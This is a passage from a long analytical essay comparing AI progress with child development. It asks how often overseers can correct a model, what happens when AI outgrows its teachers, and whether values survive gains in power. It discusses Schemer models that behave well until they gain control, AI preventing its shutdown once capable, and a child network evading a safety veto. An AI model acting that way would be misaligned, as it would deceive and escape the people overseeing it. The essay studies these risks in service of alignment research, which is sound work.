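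Estimates of individual models' time horizons are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate. The speed of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but always changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

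Doublings of AI time horizons aren't equally difficult steps, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed the easier range by March 2025, so the doublings since then are probably closer to equal.

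It is much less clear whether the same speed holds outside software. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures for real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. AI progress is fast, but the 3.6-month figure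 describes tidy tasks with a clear right answer, which make up very little of what a child learns.

### Ten times the experience

A cruder comparison ignores ability and counts only experience. A twenty-year-old has lived ten times as long as a two-year-old, so a child's experience grows roughly tenfold over those 18 years.

The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the computation that goes into training it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that this has grown fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020. The time for a tenfold rise is:

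ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.303 / 1.609 = 1.43 years

That is about 17 months, nearly 13 times as fast as the child.

The gap in speed widens as a person ages. Doubling a person's experience takes as long as they have already lived, so a two-year-old needs two more years and a forty-year-old needs forty. Training computation doubles every 5.2 months regardless of how much is already used, so only babies younger than that double their experience faster.

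Computation is an imperfect measure of experience, though, because some of it goes toward a bigger model rather than more data. If developers split a tenfold increase in computation evenly between the two, as a well-known rule of thumb recommends, the model gets only about 3.2 times as much data. At that rate, a tenfold rise in data takes nearly three years, which is still six times as fast as a child's experience grows.

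The trend may also slow down. Spending figures support it for now. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. Together these would multiply the two companies' computation by about 4.5 to 6 a year, though much of it serves customers. But the leading companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI points out that this could end within a few years. Sales of AI computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. If training computation grew only that fast, a tenfold rise would take two and a half years.

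### Three clocks

The comparisons so far measure development by calendar time and by the amount of learning. For safety, the number of chances people have to notice and correct a fault also matters. In a child, all three increase more or less together, because a year of life brings a year of experience and a year of being corrected. But a company that doubles its chips can double how much a model learns in a month without anyone checking the model more often.

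Suppose two models both go from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour one in 16 months. Model A's developers stop every two months to examine it thoroughly and fix what they find, while model B's developers do so only twice. Both models start with the same fault, and each examination has a 50% chance of finding it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 16 months | 16 months |
| Gain | 4 doublings | 4 doublings |
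| Examinations | 8 | 2 |
| Examinations per doubling | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the fault survives them all | 0.4% | 25% |

The two models are equally fast in calendar time, but the fault is 64 times as likely to survive in model B. This calculation assumes that each examination has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the tests can't detect a fault at all, it survives whether there are two tests or eight.

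Parents can correct a child many times for each unit of gain. The average child gains one logit between ages two and three, so a parent who seriously corrects the child once a week makes 52 corrections per logit. Between ten and eighteen, the child gains only 1.8 logits in 416 weeks, which makes about 230 corrections per logit. Because growth slows down, parents get more chances per step just as the child becomes able to do real damage. If a model's progress speeds up, people get fewer chances to correct it per step as it becomes able to do more damage.

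These numbers can't be compared with a figure for AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so "per unit of gain" means something different for each measure. Comparing two models on the same tasks, as in the table, is safer than comparing a model with a child.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a correction. If every training adjustment counts, AI gets far more correction than any child. In a comment under Byrnes's review, one reader described the danger as "slack", the freedom a learner has to drift between corrections. Modern training allows very little slack, far less than evolution did. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* develops the idea, arguing that slack let human aims diverge from genetic fitness once learning began to build up across generations. Byrnes asked what would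 count as slack in a system like AlphaZero, and the reader was still looking for a precise definition. But automatic adjustments correct only errors that affect the training score. Yudkowsky's skewed goal, which produces the right behaviour on every case in training, would remain unchanged after billions of them. The corrections that matter here are those in which someone compares what the model does with what they wanted.

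Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* includes a story about a learner that gets no such corrections. A demigod, Ev, designs human beings 100,000 years ago and gives them drives such as hunger and a liking for sweet things so that they will pass on their genes. She tests them in Africa, finds that they work well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking birth-control pills and exploring video games from the sofa. Byrnes calls supervision while the system runs "a bigger deal" than testing before release, because Ev did not supervise people after she left.

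The third clock also shows a weakness in the human evidence. People's values persist through childhood while parents, teachers and friends constantly correct them, and some of that persistence may result from the corrections. If so, ordinary childhoods are good evidence of how values fare under heavy supervision, but much weaker evidence of how they would fare in a learner that makes the same gain with hardly any supervision.

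### Can overseers keep up?

Adults give children power in stages. A child gets a door key, then a bank card, then perhaps the car, and at each stage the parents can see how the child handles it. Schools and laws do the same, with set ages for leaving education, driving and signing contracts. These arrangements work because each generation grows up at about the same speed as the last, so the rules still roughly fit the next child.

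Rules for AI go out of date much faster. Suppose a law takes two years to get from first draft to first use. At current rates, training computation would grow 25-fold in that time and time horizons about 100-fold, so the drafters would have to write for systems they had never seen.

Tests of AI models can fall behind quickly, as METR's have. METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 because models were becoming too capable for the first set. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the new one. Measuring a single model takes at least a week or two, and METR says it sometimes skips notable releases because it lacks the staff. METR's specialists work only on this, so a parliament or a school board is unlikely to keep up any better.

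AI developers, however, have options that parents don't. They can pause training for as long as they like. They can save a copy of the model, try something, and go back to the saved copy if it turns out badly, whereas the parents of a fourteen-year-old who has started lying can't return to age twelve and try a different approach. Developers can also test a thousand copies of the model on a thousand temptations over a weekend.

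Releases also come in steps, so the public finds some of the faults in a weaker model before a stronger one exists. Even the biggest training runs have to end, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, according to Epoch AI, which finds that they have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. The pace of progress in calendar time therefore doesn't determine the number of corrections. A developer could do 230 thorough examinations for every doubling, but it would have to go more slowly.

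Developers who pause to check a model can lose the market to a competitor, a risk a child doesn't face when stopping to be corrected. Having the means to check a model doesn't help if nobody pauses to use them. Byrnes guesses that the change to open-ended learning will take longer than a single training run, maybe a couple of years, but expects people to waste that time.

### The exchange on gradual scaling

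Joel Burget made the best-known argument that slow and steady progress will keep AI safe in a comment under Byrnes's review (listed in *All of Joel Burget's Comments + Replies*). He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computation needed in the first stage of training rises with the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. Doubling accuracy would then take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. A tenfold increase in computation, which takes 17 months at present, would improve accuracy by only 12%.

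Burget concludes that capability will probably grow fairly smoothly. If each new model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that kept the last one aligned have a good chance of working on the next. Developers can add whatever they find missing and move on. Burget makes an exception for AI that improves AI, particularly with no person involved, and would like it banned.

One weak point is inferring capability from accuracy. Pachocki's perplexity figures showed that a gain of a few percentage points in prediction can bring abilities that nobody has prepared for.

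Byrnes objected to the argument for a different reason. Over the past 100,000 years, people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains, and nobody gave them new training data along the way. Language models, by contrast, had improved over the previous six months only because human engineers kept adding layers, data and better training. Byrnes worries about open-ended learning like humanity's, which doesn't depend on adding computation, so Ord's estimate puts no limit on how fast such learning could go.

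Burget replied that the comment had been about how fast a sharp left turn would be, not whether one would happen, and that Byrnes's scenario was frightening too. Byrnes had never said that the change must come overnight. In the end, they disagreed about little except how much warning there would be. Burget would be surprised if a turn came without warning, provided progress stays continuous.

Burget's argument is sound as long as capability arrives in new models, because each release is a natural point to stop and inspect the system, though it leaves open whether many small safe steps add up to a safe large one. A system that keeps learning while it works has no such natural stopping points. It could change a great deal between two inspections while the amount of computation, which outsiders can track most easily, stayed flat.

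### When AI does the research

Burget's exception may already be coming true. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI is probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

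Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate nevertheless changed some forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before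 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and the dates for the superhuman researcher vary with the method.

| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | Automation adds no further speed | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Automation adds no further speed | Late 2027 |
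| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Staff judge this accurately | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 | The model is right about how automation feeds on itself | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone, without more chips, can set off runaway progress.

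Whether that condition holds depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose each doubling of all the research done so far yields r doublings in the quality of AI software, and AI does all the research, so the research workforce doubles whenever software quality does. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, for a total of about 15 months. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the four take seven and a half years. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

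Nobody knows the value of r for AI that does all its own research, because no such AI has existed. The formula also leaves out the chips that researchers need to test ideas. A bigger workforce sharing the same chips would spend more of its time waiting for them. Epoch AI also found evidence that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, so it may not extend to other parts of research, such as choosing which experiment to run. Lifland and colleagues concede that staff may overrate how much AI helps them. Their model also did badly at predicting the present, so its date of February 2027 deserves less trust than the general direction, on which all their methods agree.

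Faster research would put the most pressure on the third clock. At ten times the historical pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks, and METR might spend two of those measuring one model. AI could in principle speed up the checking as well as the research, but so far it has been little help in designing new evaluations, an important part of the job. When METR asked models to design some, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

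## What changes when the learner outgrows its teachers?

Even if AI progressed as slowly as a child grows up, it could continue past adult human ability. A newborn is far weaker than its parents and takes about twenty years to become roughly their equal. By then it lives among millions of other adults of similar ability, who can keep it in check when its parents no longer can. An AI system on its way to superhuman ability starts near its overseers' level and ends above it, and at that point nobody else would be able to take over the job of keeping it in check.

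### Judging, catching lies and imposing costs

Adults judge a child's work, catch its lies and make bad behaviour costly. All of this gets harder as the child catches up.

A parent can easily mark a seven-year-old's sums, but ten years later the child is doing calculus and many parents can no longer check the work. AI developers have faced a similar change. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) traces how training methods came to require less of the human teacher. At first, programmers had to write out the behaviour they wanted. With reinforcement learning they only had to write a score for it, and with a later method they only had to demonstrate it. A Stanford team taught a model helicopter to fly stunts using a program that inferred what expert pilots were trying to do from how they flew.

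In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they could recognise but could neither define numerically nor demonstrate. The program showed a person two clips at a time, and the person picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about an hour and a few hundred choices, the robot was landing its flips. OpenAI later used much the same method to train ChatGPT.

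A teacher needs at least to recognise a good result, and people may be unable to do even that with superhuman work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that training on human ratings works well for current models but will predictably fail for superhuman ones, because people won't be able to supervise them reliably. Millidge's point that checking is easier than finding still helps in mathematics, where software can check a proof, but it helps much less with a plan for reforming a health service, whose faults may take ten years to show.

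Adults are bad at spotting children's lies. Gongola, Scurich and Quas pooled 45 experiments in *Detecting Deception in Children* (2017) and found that adults told children's lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Young children usually give themselves away by a slip. Talwar and Lee (2002) left children alone with a hidden toy and told them not to peek. Most of those who peeked denied it. When the experimenter then asked what the toy might be, most of the three- to five-year-olds named it, but about half of the six- and seven-year-olds pretended not to know. If a child can learn to avoid such slips by primary school, overseers can't count on a superhuman AI to make them. But overseers can inspect a model's internal workings, which no parent can do with a child, so they may not have to rely on slips.

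The power to punish is the last form of control that parents lose. They can confiscate a fourteen-year-old's phone, but a thirty-year-old who behaves badly has to fear employers, the police and the loss of friends. Adults can restrain one another this way because they are roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes based the political theory of *Leviathan* (1651) on this equality, observing that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Overseers can shut down an AI only for as long as it can't stop them. After that, other AI systems might restrain it as adults restrain one another, although copies of one model with a shared flaw would do this badly.

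### Six-year-olds, mothers and ants

Writers have illustrated this reversal with very different pairs of creatures, and the choice of pair settles much of the argument in advance.

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude, compares the work to suddenly realising that one's six-year-old is a kind of genius. She was explaining the approach behind Claude's constitution, the document that tells the model how to behave and why. A parent in that position has to be honest, because the child will see through any bluff. The child is ahead of its parents in some ways, but they still have authority over it. Askell doesn't assume that this will last. In *The Philosopher Teaching AI to Be Good* (2026), an episode of the podcast Offline with Jon Favreau, she asked what happens when the models are much smarter than us and the child is fifteen. Giving reasons may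 still work then, but a smarter model can also find flaws in them.

The futurist Jerome Glenn compares narrow AI to a small child, general AI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult, with parental control shrinking at each stage. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) concludes that developers should align an AI at the start, then gradually loosen their control and eventually negotiate its rules with it. This is sensible advice for raising someone who will end up roughly as capable as their parents, but it assumes that the AI will catch up with its developers and not surpass them.

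In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, reversed the roles by casting humans as the child and AI as the adult. In this analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child can't check references and has to rely on whatever interview or work trial they can think up. Some applicants are Saints, who really want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever wins the child's approval, or Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and will behave perfectly until they control it. All three can pass a test designed by an eight-year-old. Cotra argues that training similarly selects a model that performs well without revealing why it does.

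One reader of Cotra's story objected that developers raise the adults they hire, and might notice early that one is turning into a Schemer. This connects the story to the developmental analogy, and it is a fair point if the signs appear while the model is still too weak to hide them. Another reader worried that a Saint with a slightly wrong idea of the child's interests could also do terrible damage. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells the story and adds that, as far as we know, nothing vastly more capable than humans has ever existed. It likens preparing for such a thing to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

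Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned at a conference in August 2025 that AI might come to control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Hinton has also compared AI to a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless they are very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The cub will outgrow its owner in strength but not in intelligence, so the owner can still build a cage for it, while a three-year-old can't build one to hold an adult.

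Hinton's remedy is to give AI "maternal instincts". A baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expects most AI mothers to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want us to die. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he calls the idea "the best I can do here, so far" and thinks only such AIs could protect us from rogue ones.

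A baby has little control. It can get milk by crying, but it can't choose who brings it up or where. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the matter, because nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Christian says care is attractive because the stronger party takes on the weaker party's goals instead of imposing its own. He also points out that carers often refuse what the other person asks for, as a parent does with a child about to push something metal into a socket. An AI mother would have to decide when to refuse us. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, fears that an AI that spoiled people would wear away their ability to care about things.

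A good mother also works towards the day when her child no longer needs her. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have* recommends a superintelligent parent for this reason, since parents gradually remove their support as the child becomes more competent. But children catch up with their mothers in about twenty years, whereas humanity might never catch up with a superintelligent parent.

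Hardly anyone has tried to build what Hinton's mother-child proposal describes. When an interviewer asked him in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, Hinton answered "Not really" (quoted in Balogh 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*). Balogh's attempt uses a tiny simulated world in which people get thirsty. A "child" network can either bring them water or earn reward from a task of its own. A "mother" network supervises the child at first and then leaves. After that, the child's own reward grows and it continues learning. The child caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

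This result follows from the design, in which the network learns to judge which actions are acceptable and a veto blocks the others, however large the reward. Balogh proves that a softer rule, which only multiplies an action's value by how caring it is, fails once the reward passes a certain size. But Balogh fixed the definition of harm in advance, prevented the child's learning from changing the veto, and never measured whether the child had become more capable than its mother. Larger rewards test whether the child resists greater temptation, but a more capable child might also find a way round the veto or do harm that the definition doesn't cover.

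In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an extreme gap between learner and teacher. He presents the imaginary memoirs of people whom ants have somehow managed to align. These people sincerely do what the ants want, so the worry about Schemers doesn't arise, but things still go badly.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. When a disease strikes, they keep building bridges, because the ants have no concept of medical research and never wanted it. In the next, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed millions of them to kill. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Humans who may only give advice can't explain infection to the ants. Humans limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick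 ant away from the nest but can't use a fungicide. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and engineers build spaceships based on its best guess. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants who understood physics would no longer be ants.

Conitzer allows that AI may not get that far ahead. It might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning with enough effort and help, and still have a useful say. He finds such a small gap hard to believe, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. So far, though, the gap in mathematics looks much more like this small one, since human experts have followed and even simplified some of AI's recent proofs.

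The table puts these pairs on the older Woodcock-Johnson curve, where that is possible.

| Comparison | The people are | The AI is | The AI's lead, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell's gifted child | parents | six years old | behind in most things |
| Glenn's family | parents | an adult | about 0 |
| Cotra's company | eight years old | an adult | about 3 |
| Hinton's sweets | three years old | an adult | about 7 |
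| Hinton's mother | a baby | its mother | off the scale |
| Conitzer's memoirs | ants | a human | off the scale |

By the rough conversion used earlier, the forecasters' threshold for ASI is 6 to 9.5 logits above the best professional, so Hinton's three-year-old is the closest match. Cotra's eight-year-old faces a smaller gap than Carlsen does against the best chess programs, and the child's gap will shrink with age.

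### Are people decent only to their equals?

A wide gap in power does no harm if the stronger side is kind. Animals are an obvious example for the reader of Turner's post who doubted that human decency would survive overwhelming power. People kill tens of billions of chickens a year, and the habits that make them considerate neighbours do little to protect chickens. On this view, people treat each other well largely because they have similar power.

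A vegan reader answered that some people clearly do care about much weaker beings, and attributed their own concern to being strongly moved by harm and suffering. Something produces that concern, so researchers can study it. The reader added that developers only have to build one mind that resembles these exceptions, not reform a whole civilisation of meat-eaters.

That shows power and kindness can go together, but not how often an upbringing produces such a person. Vegans are a small minority in nearly every country. "One mind" is also optimistic, because several companies are training AI systems and running many copies of each. And someone can care about an animal without doing what it wants, as devoted owners do when they have their cats neutered.

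Economists have measured how much ordinary fairness depends on the other side's ability to retaliate. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first gives. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) pooled results from 37 papers and found that people offer about 40% of the money in the ultimatum game. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), which covers more than a hundred experiments, reports an average gift of 28%, with 36% of people giving nothing.

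So taking away the other player's veto cuts the average share by a little under a third, to 28%. That money goes to strangers who can do nothing in return, which is more generous than the similar-power argument would predict. But this generosity may depend on which options people have. John List (2007) gave some dictators the option of also taking money from the other player. About 70% gave something when they could only give, 35% when they could also take up to a dollar, and 10% when they could take up to five dollars. The dictators in each group came from the same population and presumably had much the same values. New options were enough to change what they did, and a gain in capability also brings new options.

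Giving people power over a group has a similar effect. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made some participants leaders who decided how much they and their followers earned. A leader could take extra at a cost to the group as a whole. Among 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more ways of doing it. In a second experiment, 240 people had their honesty tested beforehand. The more honest leaders took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power as the game went on.

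Psychologists have often used a quicker method, making people *feel* powerful. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of those who wrote about having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the other group. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another's point of view. When Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people for *Many Labs 3* (2016), the difference almost disappeared.

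The most famous experiment on power has also held up poorly. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and ended the experiment after six days because the guards had become cruel. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used archival records to show that the experimenters had coached the guards and told them what results they hoped for. When Reicher and Haslam ran their own mock prison with the BBC, without such coaching, the guards were uneasy about their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

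The evidence that survives comes from games with real money, and it is limited. The participants held power for an hour or so, over strangers, for small sums, and knew that researchers were watching. An hour is long enough to show that people act differently when nobody can stop them, but far too short to show whether power changed their values or exposed values they already had. The second possibility is more awkward for an AI's overseers, because it means that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how the AI will behave once they can no longer stop it. This is the critic's point about the chief executive and the share-price ticker, and the games give it some support.

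A study of politicians in real office found a similar effect. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compared candidates who narrowly won elections to Indian state assemblies with those who narrowly lost. Who won was close to chance, yet the winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. The effect is real but not enormous, and the winners had gained power without becoming any cleverer. They also still had to face courts, journalists and voters. No experiment has given someone power that nobody else could check.

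### Successors who can say no

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that people have always faced the alignment problem, because every generation has to raise intelligent, independent successors. She thinks discussions of bargaining between equals overlook how parents care for children. Most theories of morality treat cooperation as a contract in which each side gives something up, but a father looking after a helpless infant isn't trading with it, because he has extended his own interests to include the infant's.

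Gopnik's account of care is a good answer to the idea that decency needs equal power, and it gives Hinton's proposal more substance than the word "instinct" does. But the teacher does the caring in Gopnik's examples, whereas alignment needs the pupil to care after becoming the stronger of the two. Gopnik also counts it as a success when children reject some of their parents' goals and invent better ones, since each generation lives in a slightly different world. Parents can accept that risk because if one child's new values turn out to be dreadful, the rest of the generation outnumbers that child.

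The usual answer to Gopnik is that none of these successors was superhuman. One writer compared alignment to a devout family trying to raise devout children, but conceded that this comparison has the same weakness. Such families sometimes fail, but the children who leave don't become superintelligent.

The gap in ability between parent and child often reverses in old age. Many people eventually depend on their own children, and a parent with advanced dementia can't judge the child's decisions, catch a lie about the bank account or punish neglect. Cooper, Selwood and colleagues (2009) surveyed 220 people in England who were caring for a relative with dementia. About half admitted to some abusive behaviour in the previous three months, mostly shouting and swearing, and a third reported enough for the researchers to call it significant. Three reported hitting or otherwise physically hurting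 the person.

Many of these carers were exhausted but kept doing the work, so on the whole their concern for the relative outlasted the relative's power over them. This is the most encouraging human evidence about a reversal of power. But doctors, neighbours and other relatives were often watching. The gap had also opened because the older person declined while the carer's abilities stayed much the same, so these cases don't show whether concern lasts when the carer becomes more capable.

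## Do human values hold when people gain more than usual?

If gains in capability change people's values, the values of people who gain more should change more. The ideal test would follow children into adulthood, measure both their ability and their values, and compare those who gained ability quickly with those who gained it slowly. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers have followed people's values without tracking their ability, or have followed a single very able group, so any answer has to combine evidence from separate studies.

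### When value surveys begin

Most research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He arranged ten types of value, such as power, security and benevolence, in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types on opposite sides. The ten types form four groups. Self-transcendence is concern for other people and for nature, and its opposite, self-enhancement, is the pursuit of success and power. Openness to change covers independence, novelty and pleasure, and its opposite, conservation, covers security, conformity and tradition.

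Young children can't rate words like "tradition", so psychologists show them pictures. In *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification*, an experimenter asked each of 205 seven-year-old twins in Jerusalem how they would like to be in their future life and showed them 20 cartoons, two for each type of value. A newer version uses short animations, so even five-year-olds who can't read can take it. The child watches five clips at a time and picks the one "most like you" and the one "least like you" (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024, *Value incoherence precedes value change*).

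Children's answers about their values are not merely random. According to *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, children's choices grow more consistent between the ages of five and nine, after which their consistency levels out. *Values and value-related responses in early adolescence* cites a survey of 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries, who generally ranked self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last. Some of them may have given the answers they thought adults wanted.

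Value surveys therefore start at about age five. By then, the average child has made about a third of the gain in ability between ages 2 and 25, according to McArdle and colleagues' growth curve.

| Age at first value test | Who was tested at about this age | Gain still to come by 25, in logits | Share of the gain from two to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The youngest children in the animated survey | 5.0 | 64% |
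| 7 | The Jerusalem twins | 3.7 | 47% |
| 13 | A group of gifted Americans | 1.2 | 16% |
| 21 | A national sample of Germans | 0.1 | 2% |

Under the newer test norms the gain is larger, but about two thirds of it still comes after age five. In practice, studies cover less than this, because those of young children usually last only a few years. The Jerusalem twins were born in 2004 and 2005, so following them into adulthood has only just become possible. The longest study that begins before adulthood starts at age 13 and covers about a sixth of the gain.

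### Keeping one's place and moving together

Claims that "values are stable" often refer only to rank-order stability, which means that people keep their order relative to one another. Psychologists distinguish this from mean-level stability, which means that the group's average stays the same. If every pupil in a class is tested twice and values tradition one point more the second time, the correlation between the two tests is 1, even though every pupil has changed. If half the class moves up a point and the other half moves down a point, the average stays the same but the correlation drops.

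For the developmental analogy, rank order is less useful than average level. A developer wants to know whether a model will still be honest after it becomes more capable. If a hundred models all became much less honest but kept their order, the correlation between their honesty before and after would still be high.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used two long-running German surveys in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023). One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, from about age 28 to 46. The other measured values in the general population eight times between 1990 and 2016. The study used data from 7,833 of its participants, who were born around the same time as the activists. Their average age rose from 21 to 45 over the period, though most took part for only some of those years.

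In the general population, values changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and they were still changing up to about age 40 in all four groups. The table gives the total change from 1990 to 2016 on a four-point scale, calculated from the researchers' fitted averages. Tertiary education here includes advanced vocational training as well as university.

| Values | Without tertiary education | With tertiary education |
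|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Conservation | +0.36 | +0.40 |

These shifts are noticeable but moderate, between 0.3 and 0.7 of a standard deviation. The shift in conservation partly reflects the questions used. The survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, which 45-year-olds unsurprisingly rate higher than 21-year-olds do.

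Test scores barely rise after 21, so nearly all of this change happened without any gain in measured ability. The participants did gain jobs, money and families, which may explain some of the change. But since values also change when ability doesn't, researchers can't assume that growing ability causes every change in a child's values.

The comparison by education comes closest to directly testing whether people who gain more skill also change their values more. Those who went on to tertiary education presumably gained more skill in their twenties than those who didn't, but the two groups' values changed by about the same amount. This supports the optimists only mildly, because people choose whether to go to university, and much of the difference in ability between the groups would have been there before the first survey.

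The correlations from one round to the next were moderate in both surveys, mostly between 0.45 and 0.7. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that more than 40% of all the variation in the activists' answers came from the same people answering differently at different times. They interpret this as continuing development, but steady trends in individuals explained only about 3% to 5.5% of the variation. The rest of the variation within individuals consists of ups and downs, including the error that comes from measuring a broad value with two or three questions.

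Leijen and colleagues found a similar mixture in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year study of Dutch adults. People's values changed in every generation, but the youngest people changed most. They came to care more about benevolence, independence and security and less about power and excitement, while their interest in pleasure and achievement stayed the same.

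Measuring values in broad groups can also hide changes that cancel out. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a large study in which specific values within a single group moved in opposite directions with age. The broad groups explained about 4% of the variation in participants' ages, while the most specific questions explained about 12%. Using answers to 20 specific questions, a computer could correctly pick the older of two people at least twenty years apart in age 80% of the time. Some of these differences may be due to generation rather than age, but the results suggest that the usual four groups make people's values look more stable than they are.

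Earlier studies had shown that values change readily in childhood and more slowly as adulthood approaches. Daniel and colleagues pooled 13 samples from six countries, with 7,126 children and teenagers who were each surveyed two to six times. They found that children whose values fitted together badly at the start, for instance because they rated both obedience and independence very highly, changed more afterwards. The link was about as strong at age six as in the teens. Careless answers could produce part of it, since a child who picks at random will look inconsistent on the first test and different on the second.

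Ability and values therefore both change fastest in childhood, as critics of the developmental analogy would predict. But almost everything else also changes fastest then, including the brain, the child's friends and the quality of the child's answers. Without a measure of each child's ability, we can't tell whether the children who learned quickly were the ones whose values changed.

### People who were ahead at thirteen

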